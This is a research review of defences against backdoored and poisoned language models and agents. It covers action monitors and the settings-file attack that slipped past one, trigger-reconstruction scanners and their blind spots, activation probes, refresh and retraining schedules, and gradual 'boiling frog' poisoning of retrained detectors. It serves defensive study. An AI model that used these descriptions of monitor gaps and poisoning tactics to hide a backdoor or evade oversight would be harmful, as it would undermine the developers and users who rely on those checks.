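*AgentSpy* (2026) tests a monitor that applies fixed rules to an agent's actions. The attacks came from malicious scripts rather than backdoored weights, but the monitoring task is much the same in both cases. The monitor caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in 32 other runs. All four misses involved a script that added the attacker's address to the settings of a code project. This change broke no rule because it stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace and sent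 nothing over the network. The harm would come later, if the agent sent code to that address.

Action checks also have drawbacks. Tight permissions make an agent less useful, and a sandbox without internet access is safe but prevents the agent from installing software or looking anything up. Every connection the developer adds to fix this could also be used to send out stolen data.

Human confirmation takes time and attention. *SilentCall* describes how a user may start by reviewing every command and then, after a run of good results, let the agent approve its own. A tired reviewer could also miss the theft, since 95% to 97% of the malicious commands came alongside the one the user wanted. Help Net Security argues that a data theft is worse than the friction. That is convincing for payments and outgoing email, but I doubt anyone would keep carefully approving hundreds of file reads a day.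 Users seem more likely to keep reviewing if the agent asks only about the few actions that are hard to undo.

None of these checks stops a payload that is entirely text. A coding assistant with a backdoor can write insecure code inside a perfect sandbox, and the damage happens when somebody uses the code elsewhere. *MetaBackdoor* notes that strict human confirmation would make its email attack "less direct", but the model could still reveal confidential text in its reply.

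### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A scanner examines the finished model, ideally before anyone deploys it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Microsoft scanner that caught 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data, and often memorising the poisoned examples particularly well.

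The scanner starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings and searches the results for phrases that keep appearing. It then places each candidate phrase *x* in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζB*

*A* measures the model's attention to the phrase while it processes the rest of the prompt. *H* is the uncertainty of its output, and *B* reflects the probability it still assigns to its normal answer. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each part. All three quantities tend to fall when the phrase is a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrower set of answers. The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores and tests whether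 any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that produced insecure code. In four cases it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a different phrase that also worked. Backdoors often respond to partial or altered triggers, so a scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. This could help less after further training, though, since Souly and colleagues' model soon stopped responding to similar phrases when they continued training it on clean text.

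The scanner wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of flagging none of the 13.

All the backdoors in this test came from fine-tuning and used fixed phrases, in models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner can find candidate phrases without knowing the payload, but its last step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a different kind of payload might need a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs access to the weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

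Scanners can do worse when other researchers test them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on their own poisoned models and got lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested part of Bullwinkel and colleagues' own Microsoft procedure on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 passages that the model wrote without a prompt related to the backdoor. This suggests that unprompted text may reveal a backdoor tied to a manner of speaking less readily than one tied to a fixed phrase.

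In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested other ways of finding triggers in about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for. The most successful method ranked about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. A real defender would do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list.

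Three more sophisticated methods, which used the model's gradients to build a trigger piece by piece, never recovered the real one. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. In general, a string that produces bad behaviour isn't proof that anyone planted it. In one model, 97% of the random tokens changed the answer, so the fact that the real trigger ranked first wasn't evidence that it had been planted.

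Some backdoors have no trigger string to recover. One attack in the collection made models write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up, under any name or description. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known payload and tried to work out triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

A defender can sometimes provoke the payload without finding the trigger. In *SilentCall*, the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and gave the models 1,000 ordinary prompts. At the highest temperature, the poisoned models produced the payload on 2% to 4% of the prompts, while the clean comparison model never did in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the payload because they knew what it looked like. They suggest that their command classifier could recognise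 an unknown payload, but they haven't tested this.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. To build one, a defender runs the model on contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour and finds the direction *v* in which the activations differ. The score for a new prompt with activations *h* is then

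score = *v* · *h*

and the defender investigates prompts that score above a chosen threshold. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how to do this with general examples that mention neither the trigger nor the type of backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes of this kind achieved an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the defender sets the threshold. On a service that receives a million clean prompts a day, 10,000 would be wrongly flagged at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

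Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender won't have. This is a good objection to a scan before deployment, but it matters less for a probe that runs continuously on a live model, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

Probes can also detect backdoors with harmless effects, such as changing the language of the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. Particular patterns of activation separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these patterns did not always control the switch in language. A developer who detects a trigger this way may therefore be unable to disable the backdoor by altering the same patterns.

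Removing the parts of a model that carry out a backdoor might also damage its normal abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined backdoors planted during pretraining in models with 1 billion to 24 billion weights. The components that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. A method that assumes a backdoor is separate from the model's normal components may work poorly on backdoors like these.

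The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* also left a trace. A probe could read the input's length perfectly through the final layer of the poisoned model, whereas in a clean model this information faded in the later layers. A defender could use this difference as a warning sign, but only after learning that length can be a trigger.

### Which rules go stale?

A rule can go out of date when attackers change their methods or the developer changes the system. The speeds in this table are a judgement based on how each rule works, because the studies above tested their defences at one point in time.

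| Rule | What makes it out of date | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of triggers, payloads or sources | An attacker uses anything that isn't on the list | Fast |
| Trained classifier for data, inputs or actions | New kinds of attack, or changes in normal use | Moderate to fast |
| Model scanner | New kinds of trigger or payload, or an attacker who trains against the scanner | Moderate to fast |
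| Probe on activations | Any retraining that changes the activations | With each new version of the model |
| Permissions and sandboxes | New tools, tasks or connections for the agent | Slow |
| Provenance records | Missing entries, or new evidence about an old source | Slow |

A blocklist is easy to update, but each update covers only triggers that somebody has already discovered. An attacker who sees "purple umbrella" on the list can choose another phrase for the next model. The trigger is harder to change in a model that is already deployed, so an old entry stays useful while that model is in service.

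The performance of classifiers changes less predictably over time because they can recognise things that weren't in their training data, as the one in *SilentCall* did. Their false-alarm rate can rise even if no attacker does anything new. For example, an agent that starts working with unfamiliar software will issue commands that weren't in the classifier's training data, and the classifier will wrongly flag some of them.

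When a scanner becomes outdated, its earlier results do too. *MetaBackdoor* showed that a model could pass BAIT and still contain a backdoor, so a developer who had relied on that scan would need to test the model again for length triggers. Probes need rechecking when a model is updated, because a direction that separated good and bad behaviour in one version may not do so in the next.

Permissions last longer because they don't depend on the attacker's choice of trigger. If an agent has no way to send email, a new trigger won't give it one. Permissions usually weaken through ordinary product decisions, such as connecting the agent to a mailbox and forgetting to restrict who it can write to, so a review is most useful when the agent gets a new tool or task.

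Provenance records list where data and models came from, who changed them and what their hashes were. They can't show that a file was clean to begin with, but they stay accurate for years. If a dataset that seemed safe in March turns out in November to contain poison, the developer can still use the March record to find every model trained on that dataset.

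## Does refreshing rules more often shorten the exposure window?

Refreshing rules more often shortens the exposure window a lot when defenders discover backdoors quickly, but very little when discovery takes months. A new rule helps only if it covers the trigger or the payload, and somebody usually has to find the backdoor before anyone can write that rule. No study appears to have measured how a refresh schedule affects a backdoored language model, so this conclusion rests on arithmetic and on measurements from related areas, mainly jailbreaks, antivirus software and software patches.

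### Three delays that add up

Suppose somebody discovers a backdoor *D* days after the developer deploys the model. The developer releases new rules every *T* days, and each release takes another *L* days to test and install. If discovery is equally likely on any day between two releases, the average wait for the next one is half the interval, so

mean exposure window = *D* + *T*/2 + *L*

*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), a study of the Firefox browser, counts the wait for a release in the same way. An attacker who finds a flaw *d* days before the next security update adds *d* days to users' exposure. The study also estimates that users remain exposed for 3.4 days after an update comes out, because they don't all install it at once. That delay is part of *L* in the formula.

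This table uses invented figures of 120 days for discovery and two days for each release.

| Release schedule | *D* | *T*/2 | *L* | Mean exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (*T* = 90) | 120 | 45 | 2 | 167 days |
| Monthly (*T* = 30) | 120 | 15 | 2 | 137 days |
| Weekly (*T* = 7) | 120 | 3.5 | 2 | 125.5 days |
| Daily (*T* = 1) | 120 | 0.5 | 2 | 122.5 days |

When discovery takes 120 days, going from quarterly to weekly releases shortens the exposure window by 41.5 days, or about a quarter. Going from weekly to daily saves only three more days. Halving the discovery time to 60 days while keeping quarterly releases would cut the window to 107 days, which is shorter than with daily releases and 120-day discovery. If discovery took only five days, though, going from quarterly to weekly releases would shorten the window from 52 days to 10.5.

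The release time can matter as much as the schedule. *Talos* (2017) examined open-source software and found that patches came out about a month and a half after disclosure on average, because engineers need time to understand a flaw and design a fix. It proposes quick workarounds to use until the patch is ready. A rule refresh serves a similar purpose for a language model that would take months to retrain. If *L* were 45 days instead of two, the quarterly window would be 210 days. Cutting *L* back to two days would shorten the window by 43 days, slightly more than switching to weekly releases would.

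The formula counts every day equally, but some days are more dangerous than others. Perhaps only the attacker knows the trigger before it is discovered, but once it becomes public, anyone with access to the model can try it. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, found that attacks on the software flaws they studied increased by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. Saving a few days after disclosure could therefore prevent more harm than saving the same number earlier. This is a good reason to be able to release rules quickly and to keep a trigger private until a rule is ready.

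### Scanning the model at every refresh

The refresh schedule has no effect on *D* in this formula, but it could if the developer also scanned the model at every refresh. Suppose each scan finds the backdoor with probability *p*. The first scan comes *T*/2 days after deployment on average. Finding the backdoor takes 1/*p* scans on average, so there are 1/*p* − 1 further intervals to wait:

mean time to discovery = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

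With *p* = 0.1, this comes to 9.5 intervals, or 855 days for quarterly scans and 66.5 days for weekly ones. In this case, scanning about 13 times as often cuts the time to find the backdoor by a factor of about 13.

More frequent scans also produce more false alarms. If each scan had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 4% with four scans and about 41% with 52.

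The result for weekly scans assumes that the scans are independent, so a backdoor that has escaped ten scans is as likely as ever to be caught by the eleventh. One scanner might have a 10% chance of catching any backdoor on each scan, while another always catches the same tenth of backdoors and misses the rest. They perform equally well on the first scan, but only the first scanner can catch more of those backdoors on later scans.

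| Number of scans | Found if scans are independent | Found if the scanner has a fixed blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 10% |
| 13 | 75% | 10% |
| 52 | 99.6% | 10% |

Model scanners' blind spots are probably closer to fixed. The model's weights don't change between refreshes, so a scanner that makes no random choices will give the same result every time. The BAIT scanner did not flag the length-triggered model in *MetaBackdoor*, and running BAIT daily instead of quarterly probably wouldn't change that.

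Some methods do involve chance. *SilentCall* exposed its payload by sampling many random outputs, and a larger sample would have been more likely to include it. But a developer able to run 52 such scans over a year could run them all before deployment and keep any backdoor they found from reaching users. Spreading the scans over the year makes sense only if something changes in the meantime.

The most useful change would be a new detection method. Suppose one becomes available every *M* days, each has an independent chance *p* of finding the backdoor, and the developer applies it at the next scheduled refresh. Then

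mean time to discovery ≈ *M*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *T*/2

If a new detection method appears every 180 days and has a 30% chance of finding the poisoning, discovery takes about 555 days with quarterly refreshes and 513.5 with weekly ones. If new methods appeared twice as often, discovery would take about 300 days even with quarterly refreshes. These figures are invented, and new methods may also share blind spots, but in this example the refresh interval matters much less than the supply of methods that can detect what earlier ones missed.

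*Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) describes what network security analysts do when they obtain a signature, a pattern that identifies one kind of malicious software. They search old records as well as new ones, and often discover several related infections at once. Language model developers could do something similar if they kept their old checkpoints and logs.

Tighter permissions can block an undiscovered payload, but a developer who knows that an agent doesn't need a permission has no reason to leave it in place until the next scheduled refresh.

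### Fast updates against attacks that somebody has seen

The best evidence for fast updating comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They asked a language model to write 1,000 similar prompts for each strategy, then trained an input classifier on these and on harmless prompts. This is a rule refresh because the classifier screens requests before they reach the main model, whose weights stay the same.

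Averaged over three main models, the updated classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. It cut the rate more than 15-fold for modified versions it had not seen. These rates count whole attacks, some of which involve several prompts. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Without the generated examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all of them. Simple text patterns also worked well against attacks like the observed ones, but their performance dropped more when the attacks changed.

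The modified attacks were variations on known strategies. For example, one observed attack hid its request in a Caesar cipher, and its modified version used Morse code. The result is evidence that defenders can generalise from one attack to variations on it, but not that they can anticipate a completely new strategy.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful attack after it happens. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful output can do serious damage. A backdoor that steals credentials is this kind of threat, because the first attack the developer observes may already have stolen them.

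Cisco runs a similar commercial system, described in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The system collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports every night. Software scores each threat by factors such as the type of attack and how easy it is to carry out, and analysts review the highest-scoring threats. The analysts write text-matching signatures for immediate protection, while other software generates examples of the new attack for training classifiers.

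Signatures can go out quickly because their effects are fairly predictable. Classifier updates take days to weeks because a new version might start blocking legitimate requests. Cisco first runs the new version alongside the old one without letting it block anything, then moves customers over gradually. Swanda and colleagues, citing Peng and colleagues, say that no known defence stops every attack. They report no measured detection rates or release times, so their paper explains how to organise fast updates but not how much protection those updates provide.

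Nightly collection could help against backdoors only if someone had already published a trigger or a new detection method. Cisco's system and Peng and colleagues' method both need an attack that somebody has observed or described, but a dormant backdoor produces no suspicious prompt or harmful answer to learn from.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tests the refresh interval more directly. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month and not updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so an old rule does get worse as attacks change.

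The researchers then compared retraining schedules for the detector. It started with one week of data labelled by people. Later updates used either correct labels or the detector's own predictions about which prompts were jailbreaks. The table shows the share of jailbreaks detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining schedule | Correct labels | Detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
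| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |

When the detector had correct labels, updating every two months gave nearly all of the benefit of updating weekly. When it relied on its own labels, updating every two months was no better than never updating, and only weekly updates helped noticeably. Label quality therefore mattered more than update frequency. The researchers ran each comparison only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

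Starting with a full month of labelled data also made retraining frequency less important. In the last month of the test, the detector that retrained weekly on its own labels and the one that did so monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 94.5% for the one that never retrained.

However, most of these attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a public website, and the researchers used votes on the site to simulate when people would have used each one. Two automated attacks were missing from the data, and the regularly retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of their attempts that had made the model give a harmful answer.

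A different method caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. After the model gives a harmful answer, the method separates the jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers those too. It detects attacks by their effect instead of familiar wording, so it can recognise attacks unlike any it has seen. This is decent evidence that changing the detection method can help more than repeating the same training. But the method would not find a dormant backdoor, because it only starts after a harmful answer.

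### What antivirus records show

Frequent updates seem most obviously useful for antivirus software. Krebs on Security (2010) describes tests by NSS Labs in which most products took an average of more than 45 hours to detect new threats from malicious websites. If a signature is ready after two days, a computer that collects updates daily is exposed for about 2.5 days on average, and one that collects them quarterly for about 47. The update interval accounts for most of the window because *D* and *L* in the formula are small.

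Dark Reading's *Antivirus Tools Slow To Respond To New Threats, Another Study Confirms* reports a similar pattern in findings from the security company Damballa. Antivirus products missed 70% of malicious files an hour after Damballa had identified them, 34% after a day and 7% after a month. Most of the improvement came within the first day, when a computer with old signatures would not yet benefit from it.

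Some threats go undetected even with regular updates. SecurityWeek's *Signature Based Anti-Virus Test Results* describes how Cyveillance, a security company, tested 13 antivirus products. Average detection rose from 18.9% at first to 45.7% on day 8, 56.6% on day 15, 60.3% on day 22 and 61.7% on day 30.

In these figures, later scans were less likely to catch the threats that earlier scans had missed. The share of missed threats fell by about a third in the first week, from 81.1% to 54.3%. If it had kept falling by a third each week, the products would have detected about 85% of the threats by day 30. Instead, their detection rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points after day 22. The products presumably received new signatures during the month, so repeating a scan with the old ones would have done even worse.

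HITB's *Study* reports a related result from Carbon Black, which tested 43 products on 84 malicious files. A product that had missed a file for six days would probably still miss it after 30 days.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Damballa and Carbon Black sell competing kinds of protection, and a researcher at the antivirus company Eset criticised Carbon Black's methods. The Register's *Anti-virus defences even shakier than feared* (2010) says that antivirus companies objected to Cyveillance's test because it covered only signatures, not other ways of detecting malware. But that limitation makes the test more relevant to blocklists, which work much like signatures.

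Backdoors are probably more like attacks that exploit software flaws before the public knows about them. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months, and may have lasted longer because the records didn't go back far enough. If *D* were 312 days and *L* two days, switching from quarterly to weekly releases would shorten the window by only 12%, from 359 days to 317.5.

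### What software patching shows

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, estimated how much delaying updates matters against skilled attackers. They collected reports of more than 350 campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020 and checked which could have succeeded against an organisation that updated five common programs on a particular schedule. Their records gave only the month of each event, so they calculated one result assuming the update came before any attack in the same month and another assuming it came after.

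| Delay before each update | Campaigns that could succeed, update first | Campaigns that could succeed, attack first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 58.3% |
| 1 month | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| 3 months | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 7 months | 86.1% | 87.5% |

Faster updates helped, but even an organisation that updated immediately remained vulnerable to at least a fifth of the campaigns, partly because attackers began exploiting about 40% of the flaws in the dataset before those flaws were published.

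Installing more updates did little in itself to reduce risk. As with the correctly labelled jailbreaks, most of the benefit came from knowing what to fix. An organisation that installed every new version a month late needed 357 updates over the 12 years. One that waited for a publicly known flaw, then updated a month later, needed 44, and its risk was nearly the same, at 61.1% to 66.7%.

A regular release also doesn't guarantee that users receive a fix. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) followed security fixes from the public Linux kernel to Android phones. The fixes that had arrived took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly versions of Android's kernel, but 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. The phone figure covers only eight combinations of flaw and device. Even so, a fast schedule at one stage evidently does little for users if the next stage is slow.

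Companies that build products on another developer's model could face the same problem. If a new rule had to pass through three organisations, each with monthly releases (an average wait of 15 days) and two days of testing, these steps alone would add an average of 3 × (15 + 2) = 51 days. More frequent releases won't fix every delay. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks in two healthcare organisations and found human and organisational causes as well as technical ones.

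Software patching is a good guide to what happens after a threat is discovered, but not to discovery itself. Of the 162 campaigns in Di Tizio and colleagues' data that exploited a software flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public, so defenders could often protect themselves by installing someone else's update. A list of known triggers would cover a much smaller share of the threat, since each backdoor can have its own trigger.

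The comparison applies better if the same poison reaches several developers, which could happen because many of them train on the same web crawls. If one developer discovered the backdoor and warned the others, they would stay exposed for an average of 47 days after the warning with quarterly releases, or 5.5 days with weekly ones, assuming a release takes two days to prepare.

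## Does regular retraining help, or does it let in new poison?

Retraining can remove a backdoor from the weights, which a rule refresh never does. But it does this reliably only if the new training data is free of the poison, and regular retraining keeps bringing in new data that could be poisoned. No study appears to have measured the net effect in a language model retrained on a schedule, so the answer has to come from experiments on single training runs, arithmetic, and older work on other kinds of machine learning.

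### Three ways to retrain a poisoned model

A developer can continue training the poisoned model, start again from scratch without screening the data, or screen the data and then start again. In this table, "corpus" means all the text used for pretraining.

| Kind of retraining | Effect on an existing backdoor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the poisoned checkpoint on clean data | Usually weakens it, but may leave it working | A small fraction of pretraining |
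| Start from scratch on the same corpus | Erases it, then probably teaches it again | All of pretraining and post-training |
| Start from scratch on a rescreened corpus | Removes it if the screening catches enough of the poison | The same, plus the screening and any good text it discards |

Continuing from the checkpoint takes by far the least chip time. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, post-training took about 6% as much chip time as pretraining, so starting again would have taken about 18 times as much as repeating post-training. But clean training weakens some backdoors much more than others, so continuing from the checkpoint may not be enough.

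The developer could also return to a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining, before the model had been trained on much of the poison. In Souly and colleagues' larger models, the backdoor began to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the data, a checkpoint from 30% of the way through has been trained on about 75 of them. It probably has no working backdoor yet, but a few dozen more poisoned documents might create one. The developer would therefore have to screen the remaining 70% of the data very thoroughly and repeat that part of pretraining.

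A developer who hasn't found a backdoor could easily train a new model from scratch on the same poisoned documents when building a larger model or trying a better training method. Nobody who knew about the backdoor would try to remove it by retraining on the same corpus.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that repeated two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor attacks in a new pretraining run. One backdoor produces gibberish and the other leaks the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had trained a separate model for each attack, but this experiment put both into one model, at 0.01% and 0.1% of the data. The paper's examples of the poisoned behaviour come from before any safety training. The experiment supports the idea that similar poison produces similar backdoors in different runs, but it doesn't show that the backdoors would last.

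If a backdoor returns after retraining on the same corpus, it could be weaker or stronger than before by chance. Backdoor success rates in Hu and colleagues' models varied widely with the random seed.

Screening the corpus again can remove the poisoned documents, but only if the developer has learned something since the last screening, because the same filter will pass the same documents. A new filter might catch them, and a developer who knows the trigger, or has traced the payload to particular documents, can search for them directly. The screening still has to catch nearly all of the poison. The developer also needs to check newly collected pages, since the attacker's originals may still be online.

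If the new model takes 90 days to build and test, those 90 days also count towards the exposure window, unless the developer protects the old assistant in some other way.

An old backdoor can also get into a new model through training data that an existing model wrote, which many developers use. Clarke and colleagues passed a hidden habit from one copy of a model to another through such data. They tested fine-tuning, not pretraining, and the copies started from the same weights, so the risk for a completely new model is unclear. Leaving out everything a suspect model wrote would be a sensible precaution.

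### How the risk adds up over a year

Suppose an attacker has a probability *q* of successfully poisoning the model in each retraining cycle, and the cycles are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* cycles is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With an invented value of 2% for *q*, the schedule makes a large difference.

| Schedule | Cycles per year | Chance of at least one successful poisoning |
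|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 2% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 7.8% |
| Monthly | 12 | 21.5% |
| Weekly | 52 | 65% |

The figure for weekly retraining is probably too high, because it assumes that one week of new data is as dangerous as three months of it. A week brings in about a thirteenth as much data as a quarter. If the attacker's chances shrink in proportion, *q* falls to about 0.155% per week and the risk over the year is 7.8%, the same as with quarterly retraining. In that case, the schedule doesn't affect the risk, because the developer takes in the same data in smaller pieces.

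Whether *q* shrinks depends on how the attacker gets into the data. An attacker who posts comments at a steady rate will have fewer of them in each crawl if it covers only a week. But a malicious contractor who can add 100 examples to every fine-tuning dataset has the same chance of success each time, however short the cycle is.

The chance of at least one success also doesn't account for how long each backdoor lasts. Suppose *q* stays at 2%, the developer discovers none of the backdoors, and every retraining starts from scratch on entirely new data. Each backdoor then disappears at the next cycle. Weekly retraining produces about one poisoned model a year, which stays in service for a week. Quarterly retraining produces one about every 12 years, which stays in service for three months. On either schedule, a poisoned model is in service 2% of the time on average. If each cycle instead continues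 from the previous model and the backdoors never fade, frequent retraining is much worse.

| | Quarterly, *q* = 2% | Weekly, *q* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average days exposed in the first year, if each retraining removes earlier backdoors | 7 | 7 |
| Average days exposed in the first year, if backdoors persist | 18 | 141 |

Real systems probably fall somewhere between these rows, since clean training weakens many backdoors without removing them.

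### Poison can accumulate across cycles

If a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, training on less new data at a time protects a model better. Suppose an attacker gets 20 poisoned documents into each week's data, or 260 per quarter. That would be enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor if the developer trained on the whole quarter's data at once. If the developer instead started each week from the same clean model and trained it only on that week's data, no version would be trained on more than 20 poisoned documents, and the attack would probably fail every time.

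Working like that would throw away what the model learned in earlier weeks, so developers are more likely to continue from last week's version or add the new text to a growing corpus. In a growing corpus, 20 poisoned documents a week become 100 after five weeks and 260 after 13. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did little to dilute the poison, so the clean text added over the same weeks wouldn't offer much protection.

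When training continues from the previous version, some of the earlier poison's effect may fade. As a rough model, suppose each cycle adds *m* poisoned documents and a fraction *r* of the earlier effect survives to the next cycle. After *n* cycles, the model has the equivalent of

*m*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

fresh poisoned documents. With 20 documents a week and *r* = 0.8, this total approaches 100 but never exceeds it, and 100 documents were too few in the gibberish experiment. With *r* = 0.95, the total approaches 400 and passes 250 in week 20. The values of *r* are invented, and nobody has shown that poison fades by a constant fraction. In one of Souly and colleagues' runs, the decline became slower with time, which would make old poison last longer than this model predicts.

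Frequent releases may also help an attacker learn. An attacker who can query each new version can use the trigger to test whether the last batch of documents worked, then change the next one. The cycles are then no longer independent, and *q* could rise over time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an overview that predates large language models, describes sophisticated attackers as patient and ready to adapt. It includes periodic retraining among the opportunities for such attackers, but notes that retraining may be desirable when the data keeps changing.

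### A detector that learned to ignore attacks

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied slow poisoning in a system that looks for unusual traffic on a computer network. It shows how regular retraining can help an attacker, although the study did not involve language models.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the main patterns in a large set of measurements. At any moment, the traffic on all the network's links forms a list of numbers *y*. The detector calculates *Py*, the part of *y* that the normal patterns can explain, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large:

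‖*y* − *Py*‖² > threshold

The detector learns the patterns in *P* from one week of traffic and uses them to monitor the next. An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can therefore send extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route a week earlier to make large swings there look normal. When the flood arrives, *Py* accounts for more of it, and the remainder may stay below the threshold.

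Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When chaff increased traffic on the affected links by 4% on average, the share of missed attacks doubled, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The most effective chaff was larger when the site was already busy. Letting the detector use more patterns did not solve the problem.

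The attacker did even better by starting small and adding more chaff each week. An increase of only 5% from week to week over three weeks was enough to make the detector miss half of the attacks. At each retraining, the detector learned to treat the previous week's slightly distorted traffic as normal. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* calls this a "boiling frog" strategy and reports that it needs much less chaff than a short attack and only moderately more time.

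Huang, Joseph and colleagues compare weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates hid many more attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. A detector trained only once, on clean traffic, would have been immune to this strategy but would have become less accurate as ordinary traffic changed.

The percentages don't apply to language models. Chaff gradually widens the range of traffic that a detector classifies as normal, whereas a backdoor links a particular trigger to a payload and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. The closest parallel is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or training data, if the developer keeps retraining it on recent examples.

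Systems that write their own defensive rules can have a similar weakness. Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe attacks on Polygraph, which learned signatures for computer viruses. The attackers added irrelevant features to early samples so that Polygraph built its signature around them, then dropped those features from later samples. Other researchers caused Autograph, a similar system for worms, to block legitimate traffic. Poisoned emails could also train the spam filter SpamBayes to reject so much real mail that users would probably switch it off. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can also poison the automatic updating of a language model's safety classifier.

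### Limiting an attack by time instead of by number

Most defences against poisoning assume a limit on how many poisoned documents an attacker can supply. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that this is a weak assumption on the web, where anyone can post more pages. An attacker can't go back and post them last year, however. Their method therefore gives every example a "birth date", the time when it became available for collection, and uses two measures of an attack:

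earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the latest poisoned example − date of the earliest + 1

Both count whole periods, such as months. If the attacker in the purple umbrella example posted pages in March and April, and the developer stopped collecting data in June, the attack would have an earliness of four months and a duration of two. The number of pages the attacker posted doesn't affect either measure.

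The measures depend on trustworthy dates. An attacker can put any date on their own web page, so the developer would do better to record when a crawler first saw the text. This could still fail if the developer dates the address instead of the text, because an expired domain can start serving new content at an old address.

To simulate regular retraining, Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published over 71 months from 2012 to 2017. For each month, they tested a classifier trained only on earlier months, which sorted headlines into 41 categories, such as politics and travel. They didn't test on the first 36 months because there was too little earlier data, which left 91,329 test headlines. The classifier used a small language model, RoBERTa, to turn each headline into 768 numbers. It only chose categories and didn't write text, unlike the large language models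 that run assistants.

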